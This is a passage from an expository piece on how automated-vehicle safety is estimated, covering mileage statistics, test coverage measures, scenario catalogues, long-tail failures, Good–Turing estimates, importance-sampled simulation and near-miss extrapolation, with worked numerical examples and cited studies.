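The first row is a best case, because a real fleet will almost certainly have some crashes in 1.6 million miles, including some that other drivers cause. The other rows are more realistic, and a large commercial fleet could drive the miles they require. A low-speed robot on a closed site may have a much easier target. If its owner can accept one failure per 1,000 miles, 3,000 miles without a failure are enough.

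Data on minor crashes by human drivers are unreliable because many of these crashes are never reported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that including unreported crashes raises the crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles. An automated fleet that records every minor crash could therefore look twice as dangerous as human drivers when it is equally safe.

A low crash rate does not guarantee a low death rate. Human drivers have one death for about every 174 reported crashes. Suppose an automated fleet has half as many crashes because it avoids those caused by distraction in slow traffic, but it occasionally fails to detect a pedestrian when driving fast, so that one person dies for every 80 crashes. It would cause 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles, slightly more than human drivers do. Injury rates are a better guide to the death rate than crash rates are, and serious injury rates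 are better still, but they take longer to collect.

A developer can also make a more modest claim, about the next stage of driving instead of the lifetime of the fleet. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a serious crash has a 50 per cent chance of driving another 10 million without one, but a 91 per cent chance of driving another million. Salako and Muhammad describe a policy called *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a developer starts with limited use and expands as the safe miles accumulate. This keeps the risk small while the evidence is weak, but still exposes the public to some risk at every stage, so developers also look for [ways to learn about rare failures without waiting for them on the road].

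## What test coverage means and why it stays partial

Developers can describe a rare situation and stage it on a test track or in a simulator instead of waiting for it to occur on the road. They then have to decide which situations to stage and when to stop. The usual guide is coverage, the share of a defined set of items that tests have exercised. De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) point out in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* that there is no single best way to define the set. They adopt an earlier proposal that a coverage measure should give a percentage and that testers should be able to reach 100 per cent in practice. Miles driven don't qualify because the total has no upper limit. A measure that qualifies needs a finite list, and full coverage shows only that the tests exercised every item someone chose to include.

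### Code and neurons

For ordinary software, test coverage often means branch coverage. An "if" statement sends a program down one of two branches, and branch coverage is the share of branches that at least one test has taken. Suppose a braking program checks whether an object is ahead and then whether the road is wet. One test with an object on a wet road and another with a clear, dry road would take all four branches, but neither would cover an object on a dry road. With 30 such checks in a row, two tests could still take all 60 branches, although there are more than a billion routes through the program. Branch coverage is still worth having, because code that no test has run could contain any mistake.

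A typical neural network has hardly any branches. It applies the same multiplications and additions to every image, so processing one photograph of an empty road runs nearly all of its code. The network stores what it has learned in the numbers it multiplies by, which branch coverage does not measure.

Researchers have therefore proposed *neuron coverage*, which *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines as the percentage of neurons that at least one test activates. Several finer versions now exist, but they seem to be poor guides to whether tests expose mistakes. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) describes a small experiment with 200 test sets of 1,000 inputs each. Some inputs were adversarial, meaning they had been altered slightly to make the network fail. One of the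 most advanced coverage measures tended to give lower scores to sets with more adversarial inputs, with a correlation of −0.54, whereas a useful measure should have given them higher scores. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, cite another finding that methods designed to raise coverage uncover fewer defects than methods that search directly for changes that increase the network's error.

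A test set can also reach high neuron coverage because it has the same biases as the training set, according to *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024). If the training photographs include no wheelchairs, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to wheelchairs, so tests without wheelchairs could activate every neuron.

### Requirements and operating conditions

Requirements coverage is the share of written requirements that have at least one test. Full requirements coverage would not have prevented the crash in Tempe, because the specification did not account for pedestrians trying to cross the road away from a crosswalk.

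A developer can also measure coverage of the operational design domain (ODD). *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats each condition as a dimension and multiplies the ranges to get a volume. Suppose a car has to handle other vehicles cutting in at speeds of 10 to 30 m/s, with gaps of 5 to 55 metres, on dry or wet roads. The volume is 20 × 50 × 2 = 2,000. If engineers prove that the car is safe at 10 to 25 m/s, with gaps of 20 to 55 metres, on dry roads, they have verified a volume of 15 × 35 × 1 = 525, or 26 per cent of the total.

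A single test at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres is a point with no volume, so even a million such tests would cover 0 per cent. To claim more, engineers have to assume that the car behaves similarly at nearby speeds and gaps. This assumption is reasonable for brakes but riskier for a trained network. One of the steering networks that Ghalan and colleagues verified performed worst at disturbance strengths between those they had captured. The percentage also gives equal weight to every part of the volume. In this example, the unverified 74 per cent includes all the wet roads and all the shortest gaps, where crashes are most likely.

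### Ninety-five trillion combinations

Engineers often divide each range into a few values so that they can count combinations. With 20 parameters, such as speed, gap, rain and the colour of a pedestrian's coat, and five values for each, there are

5²⁰ ≈ 95 trillion

combinations. At one simulated test per second, 10,000 computers would need about 300 years to run them all.

*Pairwise testing* reduces this number by requiring only that every pair of values appear together in at least one test. It relies on research that NIST, the US standards institute, did between 1999 and 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two parameters caused most of the software failures in those studies, and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. For example, testing all pairs could find a fault that appears only when altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2,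 whatever the other parameters are.

Fifty tests are enough to cover every pair of values among 20 parameters with five values each. Any two parameters have 25 pairs of values, so at least 25 tests are needed, and 25 can cover up to six parameters. To cover 20, a tester can arrange the parameters in a grid of four rows and five columns. The first 25 tests treat each row as one parameter, giving every parameter in the row the same value. The next 25 do the same with the columns. Any two parameters are in different rows or different columns, so at least one set of 25 tests includes all their pairs of values.

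This method needs fewer tests because it leaves out most of the larger combinations. Three parameters have 125 combinations of values, and 50 tests can include at most 50 of them, or 40 per cent. For six parameters, the share is at most 0.3 per cent. If the car fails to detect pedestrians only when it is dark, the road is wet and the pedestrian's coat is black, the tests may never combine those values.

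Engineers can cover larger combinations by running more tests. NIST has found no failures that involved more than six factors, so its *Combinatorial testing* describes tests of all five-way or six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive". Covering every six-way combination here takes at least 15,625 tests, which is feasible in a simulator. But the evidence comes from software such as databases, web browsers and medical devices, and slides published by NASA call for more empirical work. A trained detector takes in millions of pixel values, and its mistakes may depend on more than six factors.

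Testing combinations of listed parameters cannot cover a parameter missing from the list. Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives the example of a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A person, a pole and a stop sign are all familiar, but tests could cover every pair of them without including whether the pole is fixed.

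### Scenario catalogues

Developers try to avoid such omissions by building catalogues of traffic scenarios. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving that ended in 2019, described each scenario in six layers.

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Road shape and surface | Three lanes, gentle bend |
| Signs, barriers and other fixtures | Speed limit of 120 km/h |
| Temporary changes | Roadworks close the right lane |
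| Vehicles, people and other movable objects | A van cuts in |
| Weather and light | Light rain at dusk |
| Digital information | A radio message warns of the roadworks |

The layers work as a checklist, so an engineer who has described the van and the weather still has to consider roadworks. But somebody has to think of what belongs in each layer, such as an articulated bus in the fourth.

PEGASUS also distinguished scenarios by how much detail they give. A *functional* scenario is a description in words, such as "a van cuts in". A *logical* scenario adds ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 55 metres, and a *concrete* scenario fixes each value, such as 25 metres. Testers can run only concrete scenarios. One test of each entry could therefore fully cover a catalogue at the functional level, even if the car passed the cut-in test at 25 metres and would have crashed at 15.

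ISO 34502, a 2022 standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, groups scenarios by what they disturb. Glare disturbs perception, a van cutting in disturbs the car's path through traffic, and a gust of wind disturbs its control. Developers look for causes within each group and set ranges for what is reasonably foreseeable. A scenario counts as covered when tests have explored those ranges, so coverage depends on where the ranges end. Suppose engineers set the smallest tested gap at 8 metres because only one in 1,000 recorded cut-ins was closer. At that rate, a fleet that met 100,000 cut-ins a day would find about 100 of them outside the tested range.

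De Gelder and colleagues tested several measures of coverage on a public set of drone recordings from German motorways. They defined ten categories of scenario, such as a vehicle cutting in, and 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane right". One measure counts the recorded examples of each category with each tag, up to a required number, and averages the results. Coverage was 100 per cent when they required ten examples of each of the 180 pairings, but it eventually fell as they raised the requirement, because some pairings were rare. For example, only 12 of the scenarios in which a car changed lanes with another vehicle behind it also had the tag "changing lane right". None of the tags described the weather, so the score did not measure whether the recordings covered different weather conditions.

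Another measure is the share of recorded moments that belong to at least one category. This share was about 75 per cent, and adding the category "no leading vehicle" raised it to 100 per cent without any new data. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also give 100 per cent.

Finer categories capture more differences between scenarios but need more data to fill. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) used a neural network to sort scenarios from the same recordings into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then calculated how many scenarios a dataset would need for a 95 per cent chance of including every known category and one hypothetical category that nobody had seen.

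| Known categories | New category occurs once in 1,000 scenarios | Once in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 3,853 | 296,881 |
| 128 | 29,986 | 301,999 |
| 253 | 35,773 | 296,292 |

The figures are approximate because Roßberg and colleagues ran far fewer simulated draws than their method called for. By the once-in-1,000 test, the same 14,000 or so recorded scenarios are enough for 64 categories but not for 128. In the last column, the number of categories hardly matters because the imagined category is the hardest to find. Finding it takes about three times the average interval between its appearances, the same formula as for failure-free miles. The calculation assumes that only one category is missing.

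### The long tail

There may instead be thousands of missing categories. Suppose two fleets each have one hazardous event per 100,000 miles. Fleet A's events have ten causes, each leading to an event once in a million miles. Fleet B's events have 100,000 causes, each leading to an event once in 10 billion miles.

Ten million miles of testing produce about 100 events in either fleet. Fleet A's engineers see each cause about ten times. They fix all ten causes, and the hazardous events stop. Fleet B's engineers see about 100 different causes, nearly all of them once. Fixing ten of these causes raises the average distance between events from 100,000 miles to 100,010, and fixing all 100 raises it to 100,100. They would have to find and fix 50,000 causes to halve the rate of events, which would take almost 7 billion miles of testing.

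Fleet B has a *long tail*, or heavy tail, meaning very many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Koopman's slides for a NASA workshop, *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), give a similar example. If there are 100,000 causes of surprises, engineers see only 1 per cent of them in a billion miles of testing, and fixing those raises the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), his summary of a paper, warns that a developer who only test-drives vehicles and fixes the failures that occur may never reach acceptable safety.

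It is uncertain how closely real driving resembles fleet B, and Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide. A real fleet probably has some common causes and many rare ones, so early repairs help much more than later ones. The example also assumes that each repair removes only one cause. *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this assumption, arguing that the world varies in so many ways that its unusual combinations are too numerous and too different for one patch to fix many of them. But some changes remove many causes at once. A car that slows down whenever its radar detects something its camera can't identify may cope with a parade float, a fallen wardrobe and an escaped cow. Koopman recommends changes of this kind. He wants developers to generalise from the events they have seen to classes of unusual situations, and to build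 cars that detect surprises.

A situation can be common on the road but rare in the training data. Koopman mentions an early detection system that had trouble with people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or roadworks. He defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in training, and attributes every mistake that isn't due to an equipment defect to an edge case. This is too broad, because some mistakes come from design choices. In Tempe, Uber's software was designed to discard the pedestrian's tracking history, and more training data would not have changed that.

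### Estimating what nobody has seen

Engineers can tell fleet A from fleet B by counting repeats. After 100 events, almost every cause in fleet A has appeared several times, while almost every cause in fleet B has appeared only once. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, turns this into a number. If a sample contains *n* events and *f*₁ of the causes have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next event has a new cause is about

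*f*₁ / *n*

For fleet A, this is close to 0 in 100. For fleet B, it is close to 100 in 100.

For a less extreme example, suppose a shuttle's engineers record 500 hard stops and sort them by cause. Twenty causes, such as a kite and a burst water main, appear once each, and every other cause appears at least twice. The estimate is 20/500, so about 4 per cent of future hard stops will have causes not yet on the list. If the shuttle stops hard once every 1,000 miles, a new cause will appear about every 25,000 miles at first.

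This works because, if we remove one stop from the record, its cause will be absent from the other 499 only if that stop was the sole example. Repeating this for every stop gives 20 "new" causes in 500 tries.

The estimate doesn't measure how many causes are missing or how dangerous they are. The 4 per cent could consist of 50 causes or 50,000, and either set might include a fatal one. Causes may still be missing even when the result is zero. If the engineers freeze their list and the next 500 stops bring no new cause, they can use the formula for failure-free miles to conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, only that new causes account for less than 0.6 per cent of stops.

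Like that formula, the estimate assumes that events are independent and conditions match those in service. If 30 of the stops happened in one storm, they are closer to one observation than to 30. If all 500 happened in summer, the estimate does not apply to icy conditions.

The result also depends on how finely engineers sort the events. "Animal in the road" may have appeared 12 times, but "dog on a long lead" only once. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the Good–Turing idea from conditions with no examples to conditions with too few. They tested it on data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 conditions, and adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement raised this to 78. With still finer categories, about 95 per cent of use fell in conditions with fewer than five examples. Pal and colleagues found a similar figure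 for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They present the agreement as evidence of a general problem, but a small sample divided into enough categories will always look sparse. For a car, the useful categories are those that affect how it should behave.

A developer who checks the estimate after every test may stop when it is low by chance. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, address this with an upper limit that holds, with a chosen confidence, at every point in the test. Developers can check the limit as often as they like and stop once it is low enough. Li and colleagues tried the method on records of AI coding assistants, not vehicles. The basic method needs independent tests that represent real use, but they also extend it to tests drawn from a different distribution. They note that nobody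 can set a useful limit before seeing data, because a heavy enough tail could keep the chance of a new failure close to 100 per cent.

### Choosing tests by risk

Many researchers look for dangerous cases deliberately instead of sampling at random. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies and found that 87 tried to identify or generate such cases, often by searching in simulation. A developer can also search recordings it already has. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) proposes dividing these recordings into *risk slices*, such as night scenes, distant pedestrians and people partly hidden by vehicles. A language model suggests slices, and engineers review them. Each slice gets a weight that reflects how severe, common and hard to detect the danger is, and how likely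 people are to overlook it because the system performs well on average. Software then tags the images and ranks them by total weight.

Hüger applied this to 1,000 images from a car's front camera and selected 200 of them in three ways. He counted an image as a critical failure if it had at least one risk tag and the pedestrian detector missed at least one person in it.

| Selection method | Critical failures among 200 images |
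|---|---|
| Random | 68 (34.0%) |
| Simple rules imitating a human choice | 70 (35.0%) |
| Highest risk scores | 197 (98.5%) |

A reviewer with time for only 200 images would therefore see nearly three times as many critical failures by following the risk scores. But most of this gain comes from the definition of a critical failure, which requires the image to have a tag. The software left 634 of the 1,000 images untagged, so random selection would average at most 36.6 per cent critical failures even if the detector missed somebody in every image. If the random sample had the usual share of tagged images, the detector missed somebody in about 93 per cent of them, compared with 98.5 per cent of the images with the highest scores. The scores mostly helped by selecting tagged images, rather than by identifying the tagged images in which the detector was most likely to fail.

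The detector was also very weak, missing 95.5 per cent of the pedestrians in the random sample, so almost any image with people in it would have exposed a failure. A good detector would provide a harder test of the method. Some of the tags also came from a detector, which can't tag people as distant if it doesn't detect them.

The 98.5 per cent figure does not measure coverage of the dangers. The 1,000 images included only two that the software tagged as night scenes and three with glare, and the 200 with the highest scores included none with glare. Hüger therefore recommends that the results also list which slices have too few examples. He also dropped a slice for pedestrians at crosswalks because the software couldn't tag it reliably. A developer who looked only at the remaining slices might not notice that it was missing.

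### People have not seen everything either

Human drivers don't encounter every situation before they get a licence. Britain's practical driving test lasts about 40 minutes and covers very little of what a scenario catalogue would list. A new driver may meet a herd of cows the day after passing and will probably cope, so it can seem unfair to expect more of a machine.

ISO 21448 doesn't make complete coverage a condition of release, though this would be a good objection if it did. The driving test can be short because the examiner can assume the learner knows what cows are and that they may wander. Nobody can assume that of a car's software, so the developer has to supply evidence. A gap in the software also affects every car in the fleet, unlike a gap in one driver's knowledge.

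Koopman agrees that people have edge cases too, but argues that they often sense something is odd and slow down while they work it out. He once saw a person beside the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed, then realised the dog was standing on its hind legs because it was straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash. In his view, machine learning lacks this common sense and tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. Robotaxi companies use remote assistants for these situations, but they can help only if the car detects that it needs them.

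Developers can test part of this ability directly. They could keep some kinds of object out of the training data and the catalogue, stage encounters with them, and record whether the car slows down, keeps clear or asks for help. If they chose 300 kinds at random from a long list and the car responded safely to every one, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that it would fail on less than 1 per cent of the list. That claim would not cover kinds of object that nobody had thought to put on the list.

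## Simulation and accelerated testing

A crew can stage a limited number of encounters a day on a test track, but a simulator can run millions, including ones too dangerous to try with real people. Developers use simulators both to find failures and to estimate how often they will occur on the road. These aims need different methods. A search that produces 50 crashes gives engineers 50 events to study and perhaps prevent. But because the search targets crashes, it doesn't show whether the car would crash once every 1,000 miles or once every billion miles.

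### Searching for crashes

In *adaptive stress testing*, a program learns to make a simulated car fail. Koren and colleagues applied the method to automated cars in 2018. The program controls things the car can't control, such as a pedestrian's steps or the noise in a sensor. It gets a score after each run and adjusts its choices to raise the next score. A crash earns a high score, but every unlikely event lowers the score, usually by the logarithm of its probability, so the best-scoring run is the most likely way to crash.

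Suppose a car hits a pedestrian if she suddenly sprints, which has a one in 1,000 chance, or if she hesitates three times, each with a one in 50 chance. The logarithms of these probabilities add up to −6.9 for the sprint and −11.7 for the hesitations, so the program chooses the sprint as the more likely route to a crash. Without the penalty for unlikely events, it might make her leap under the wheels, and the engineers would learn nothing from that crash. If the program finds no crash, the car may be safe, or the search may have missed a crash.

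Searches get stuck because most runs contain nothing to learn from. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trained a neural network to crash a simulated car by controlling the eight nearest vehicles. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes left or right or choose one of 31 rates of acceleration, which makes 33⁸ (about 1.4 trillion) combinations at each step. The network scored 20 points for a crash and nothing otherwise.

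The network made no progress with ordinary training. It learned to cause crashes after the researchers discarded the 99.3 per cent of steps in which no crash was close. In one crash, a vehicle cut in front of the car while two others closed in from behind on either side. This score did not penalise unlikely behaviour, so engineers would still have to judge whether such a situation could happen and whether any driver could have avoided the crash.

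A simulator can also generate hazards within ordinary traffic. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) defines each hazard by a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver might fail to brake when the vehicle ahead is within 20 metres and at least 5 m/s slower. In one simulated test of Autoware, an open-source driving system, the Autoware vehicle braked to a stop after another vehicle cut in, then pulled away so slowly that the vehicle behind ran into it.

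Sun and colleagues call this an unknown unsafe event. They had programmed the aggressive cut-ins and inattentive drivers themselves, and discovered only the combination and Autoware's slow recovery between the two. The simulator could not have produced a hazard that nobody had programmed, such as a fallen wardrobe. Shimanuki and colleagues note that firms such as Waymo and Nvidia rely heavily on simulated scenarios but keep much of their method secret, so it is hard to tell how far companies have overcome this limitation.

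### Estimating a rare failure rate

Engineers must decide what counts as a failure before they can estimate a failure rate. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) gives the example of a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it. The paper measures safety on a continuous scale, such as the shortest time to a collision during a run, instead of judging whether the car acted correctly. Engineers can estimate the probability that this measure falls below a threshold in normal traffic.

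The basic way to estimate the probability of failure is to simulate normal traffic *n* times and count the failures. If the true probability of failure in a run is *P*, the estimate's typical relative error is about 1/√(*nP*). For a one-in-a-million failure, an error of 10 per cent requires *nP* = 100, or 100 million runs.

*Importance sampling* makes the failure more common and then corrects for having done so. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of a run *x* in real traffic and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if the run ends in a failure and 0 if it doesn't. After *n* runs, the estimate is

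*P* ≈ (1/*n*) × the sum of *I*(*x*) × *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

The ratio *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) is the run's weight. If the simulator makes an event 1,000 times as common as it really is, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

Suppose the vehicle ahead brakes violently in one run in 10,000, and the automated car then crashes one time in 100. The crash rate is one in a million. If the simulator makes the vehicle ahead brake violently in every run, 10,000 runs will produce about 100 crashes. Each has a weight of 1/10,000, so the estimate is

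100 × 0.0001 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁶

with an error of about 10 per cent. The developer has saved 99.99 per cent of the runs.

### A confident wrong answer

Suppose the car in this example also hits cyclists who ride out from behind parked vans, in four of every million runs in real traffic. The true crash rate is then five in a million. But the simulator makes the vehicle ahead brake in every run and never produces the cyclist, so the estimate is still one in a million. A million simulated runs would shrink the apparent error to 1 per cent, but the estimate would remain a fifth of the true rate.

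Feng and colleagues state that avoiding this requires *q*(*x*) to be above zero for every run that could happen in real traffic and end in a crash. Even that may not help in practice. If the simulator produces the cyclist crash once in 100 million runs, 400 times less often than real traffic does, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that 10,000 runs will not include it. If it did turn up, its weight of 400 would raise the estimate to about 4 per cent. The method is right on average, but only because about one estimate in 10,000 is far too high and the rest are too low.

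Developers can keep every run's weight at or below 2 by drawing half the runs from normal traffic. But they would need about 750,000 runs from normal traffic to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the crash involving the cyclist at least once. A separate search for failures might find that crash sooner, and the developers could then make cyclists more common in the simulator.

### Two thousand times fewer runs

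Feng and colleagues used a neural network to choose *q*. They modelled normal traffic from recordings of real driving, and the simulated vehicles followed that model most of the time. At selected moments, the network made one vehicle do something dangerous, with a probability it had learned, and the researchers weighted the results to correct for this. They compared how many runs each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

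| Test | Runs in normal traffic | Accelerated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 metres, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 |

On the two-lane highway, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often in the accelerated runs as in normal traffic. The method cut the number of runs needed by a factor of only about 2,100, because the crashes had different weights. With equal weights, about 9,000 runs would have been enough instead of 91,000.

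For that highway, the researchers also simulated normal traffic 234 million times, and the two methods gave matching rates for each type of crash, which is strong evidence that the weighting worked there. On the tracks, a real Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles. Driving 25 million ordinary tests there would have been impossible, so the saving was calculated rather than measured.

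In one comparison, the researchers trained another network as the sampler, using runs that it had generated itself. Its estimate of the crash rate was too low, even though the growing number of crashes it caused during training looked like success. The researchers could tell because they already knew the crash rate from runs in normal traffic. A developer who used the method because such runs were impractical would not have that check.

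The study varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles. Feng and colleagues suggest extending it to conditions such as weather, though this would require large amounts of new data.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, explain why more conditions make the problem much harder. Dangerous events are rare, and describing a traffic situation takes a huge number of variables, so nearly all the data contain no information about danger. They argue that this matters more than whether the events form a long tail. A long tail makes repairs harder, but even a single cause that leads to a crash once in a billion miles is very hard to measure or learn from.

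They prove a version of this for neural networks, which learn by averaging many small corrections. Suppose one example in a million is dangerous, the corrections from the other examples cancel out on average, and corrections are typically the same size for both kinds of example. The average over all the data then has at least a million times the variance of an average that counts only the dangerous examples, which makes the useful signal hard to detect. A safer car makes this problem worse because it produces fewer dangerous examples.

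Importance sampling also becomes less efficient as decisions accumulate, because a run's weight is the product of the ratios for every decision in it. Suppose a simulator slightly changes the odds of everything eight vehicles do, so that each decision is equally likely to multiply the weight by 0.9 or 1.1. Eight vehicles deciding ten times a second make 1,000 decisions in 12.5 seconds. Each decision raises the average squared weight by 1 per cent, so after 1,000 decisions it is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. It would take roughly 21,000 weighted runs to provide as much information as one unweighted run. Feng and colleagues avoid most of this loss by changing behaviour only at critical moments, since an unchanged decision multiplies the weight by 1.

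### A crash rate for Autoware

TeraSim uses the same method with a wider range of hazards, including pedestrians, cyclists and roadworks. Sun and colleagues ran about 6,000 simulated drives over 936 hours to test the part of Autoware that plans the car's path. They estimated 4.16 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 2,000 times the rate they give for human drivers.

The simulator gave the planner the exact position of everything and the colour of the traffic lights, so sensor errors cannot explain the crashes. Some, like the collision after the slow restart, may have been mainly other drivers' fault. The human rate also appears to cover only reported crashes, but including unreported ones would roughly double it, which would only reduce the factor of 2,000 to about 1,000.

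A difference this large is useful even if the simulator is inaccurate. If the simulator overstated the crash rate of Autoware's planner tenfold, the planner would still crash about 200 times as often as a person. For a car that appeared to be 20 per cent safer than a person, a much smaller error could reverse the conclusion. The estimate applies to one open-source planner, not to the software in a commercial robotaxi. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan is an author of all three studies, so other groups still need to show that the method works as well for them.

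### Learning from near-misses

Engineers can also estimate a crash rate without any crashes, by measuring how close cars come to crashing. A common measure is *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles without a crash. The time to collision falls below 1 second 1,000 times, below 0.8 seconds 200 times and below 0.6 seconds 40 times. Each time the threshold drops by 0.2 seconds, the count is divided by five. If this pattern continues down to zero, the fleet will have 0.32 collisions per million miles, or about one every 3 million miles.

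*Extreme-value theory* justifies extending the trend better than extending a line on a graph by eye. For a wide range of distributions, the values beyond a high threshold nearly follow one family of curves. The share of near-misses that go at least *y* beyond the threshold is (1 + *ky*/*s*)^(−1/*k*), where *s* sets the scale and *k* the shape. As *k* approaches zero, the share falls by a constant factor with each equal step in *y*, as in the example, where each step divides it by five.

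A small change in the curve's shape can greatly change the predicted collision rate. A curve with *k* = 0.1 that also passes through 1,000 and 200 predicts 50 events below 0.6 seconds instead of 40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this curve predicts 1.9 collisions per million miles, six times as many.

The method also assumes that collisions are the most extreme near-misses. That is plausible for a car that brakes a little late, because it will have many close calls for each crash. It is less plausible for a car that keeps a wide margin from every pedestrian it detects but occasionally fails to detect one. If such failures caused one collision per million miles, the true rate would be 1.32 instead of 0.32, and the near-miss record might look almost the same.

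Betschinske and colleagues describe studies by Åsljung and others that applied the method to recordings of ordinary driving. The predicted collision rates were consistent with traffic statistics, and the method needed far less driving than a failure-free test. But the predictions depended heavily on which measure of closeness the researchers chose. Agreement with human crash statistics also doesn't show that the method works for automated cars, whose crashes may have different causes.

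Engineers can measure how close an emergency brake's software came to braking needlessly. Outsiders cannot easily repeat this analysis because it uses data from inside the system.

### Whether the simulator is right

All estimates from simulation depend on how well the simulator represents the road. Betschinske and colleagues report that models of sensors, surroundings and vehicles are still not accurate enough to fully replace real driving. A simulated camera might leave out the glare from a wet road that would hide a pedestrian from a real camera. TeraSim's crash estimate avoided this problem because the planner received perfect information, but the estimate therefore could not include any failure that begins with a sensor.

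Developers commonly test new software by replaying recorded drives through it, which avoids simulating the sensors. Replay works less well when the hardware changes, because a camera mounted 20 centimetres higher, for example, would have recorded a different view. The car parts company ZF announced in 2021 that it could convert old recordings into what new sensors would have recorded, but Betschinske and colleagues found no published details of the method.

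Simulated drivers also have to behave like real ones. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* gives the example of a vehicle entering a roundabout as another approaches. If simulated vehicles keep further apart than real ones, the simulator will underestimate how often real vehicles crash. Suppose real drivers leave a dangerously small gap in 1 per cent of entries and simulated drivers in 0.2 per cent. If those gaps cause all the crashes, the estimate will be a fifth of the real crash rate.

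Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019) point out in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* that recordings may not contain the rarest behaviour at all. If a traffic model built from recordings gives wrong-way driving a probability of zero, *p*(*x*) is zero, and a crash with a wrong-way driver adds nothing to the importance sampling estimate even when the simulator produces one. Extra runs cannot fix this. Sarkar and Czarnecki instead estimate rare behaviour from a theory of how people make imperfect decisions, which replaces the missing data with an assumption about drivers.

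To check a simulator, engineers can stage the same encounters on a track and compare the car's path, braking and sensor readings. If the simulator and track agree in 300 random encounters, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the simulator is wrong in less than 1 per cent of similar encounters. That may be enough to compare two versions of the software, but it only weakly supports an estimate of one crash per million encounters, because all of those crashes could fall within the 1 per cent. Tracks are also much simpler than public roads, so a simulator that matches the track may not match a busy street.

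### Learned world models

A *world model* is a neural network that learns from recorded driving to generate what the car's cameras would see next, given what they have just seen and what the car does. It replaces both the traffic simulator and the graphics. GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, generates driving videos from earlier video, written descriptions and the car's actions, so an engineer could describe roadworks at dusk instead of building them by hand.

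Sun and colleagues, who were presenting a different kind of simulator, considered these world models visually realistic but often wrong about how people behave and vehicles move. They thought the models were suitable only for short scenarios because the errors grow as a simulation continues. The models they discussed came from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may stay realistic for longer.

Longer realistic videos from a world model would help most with finding failures, since engineers can watch a simulated crash and reject it if a lorry passes through a wall. Estimating a crash rate is harder, because the world model must also produce each kind of behaviour as often as it really occurs, and its training recordings contain very few crashes. If a developer trains the world model and the driving software on the same recordings, both may fail to learn the same rare objects, and the simulator would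 then seldom test the car on what it handles worst.

### Ten ways to drive less

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing that ISO 21448 would otherwise require for driver assistance and automated driving. The table gives a main weakness of each.

| Approach | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Count only failures likely to cause harm | Needs sound figures for how often they do |
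| Measure a more frequent event that precedes the failure | The link between the two may change with the system |
| Test redundant channels separately | They may fail from a shared cause |
| Accept less certainty | Unsafe systems pass more often |
| Check the results as they arrive (sequential testing) | Rarely reduces the minimum distance |
| Use prior knowledge (Bayesian statistics) | No standard way to justify the prior |
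| Drive routes chosen to expose failures | No demonstrated way to correct for the choice |
| Extrapolate from near-misses | Depends on the measure and the shape of the tail |
| Replay old recordings | They may not match new sensors |
| Test selected scenarios | No agreed level of sufficient coverage |

Some of these can save a lot of driving. Suppose the limit of one needless emergency stop per 2 million miles is meant to prevent rear-end collisions. If another vehicle is close behind in one needless stop in five, and a quarter of those drivers hit the car, only one needless stop in 20 causes a collision. The developer could then allow one needless stop per 100,000 miles, which cuts the test from 6 million miles to 300,000. But the figure of one in 20 needs its own evidence, and it would be wrong for a car that tended to brake needlessly in heavy traffic.

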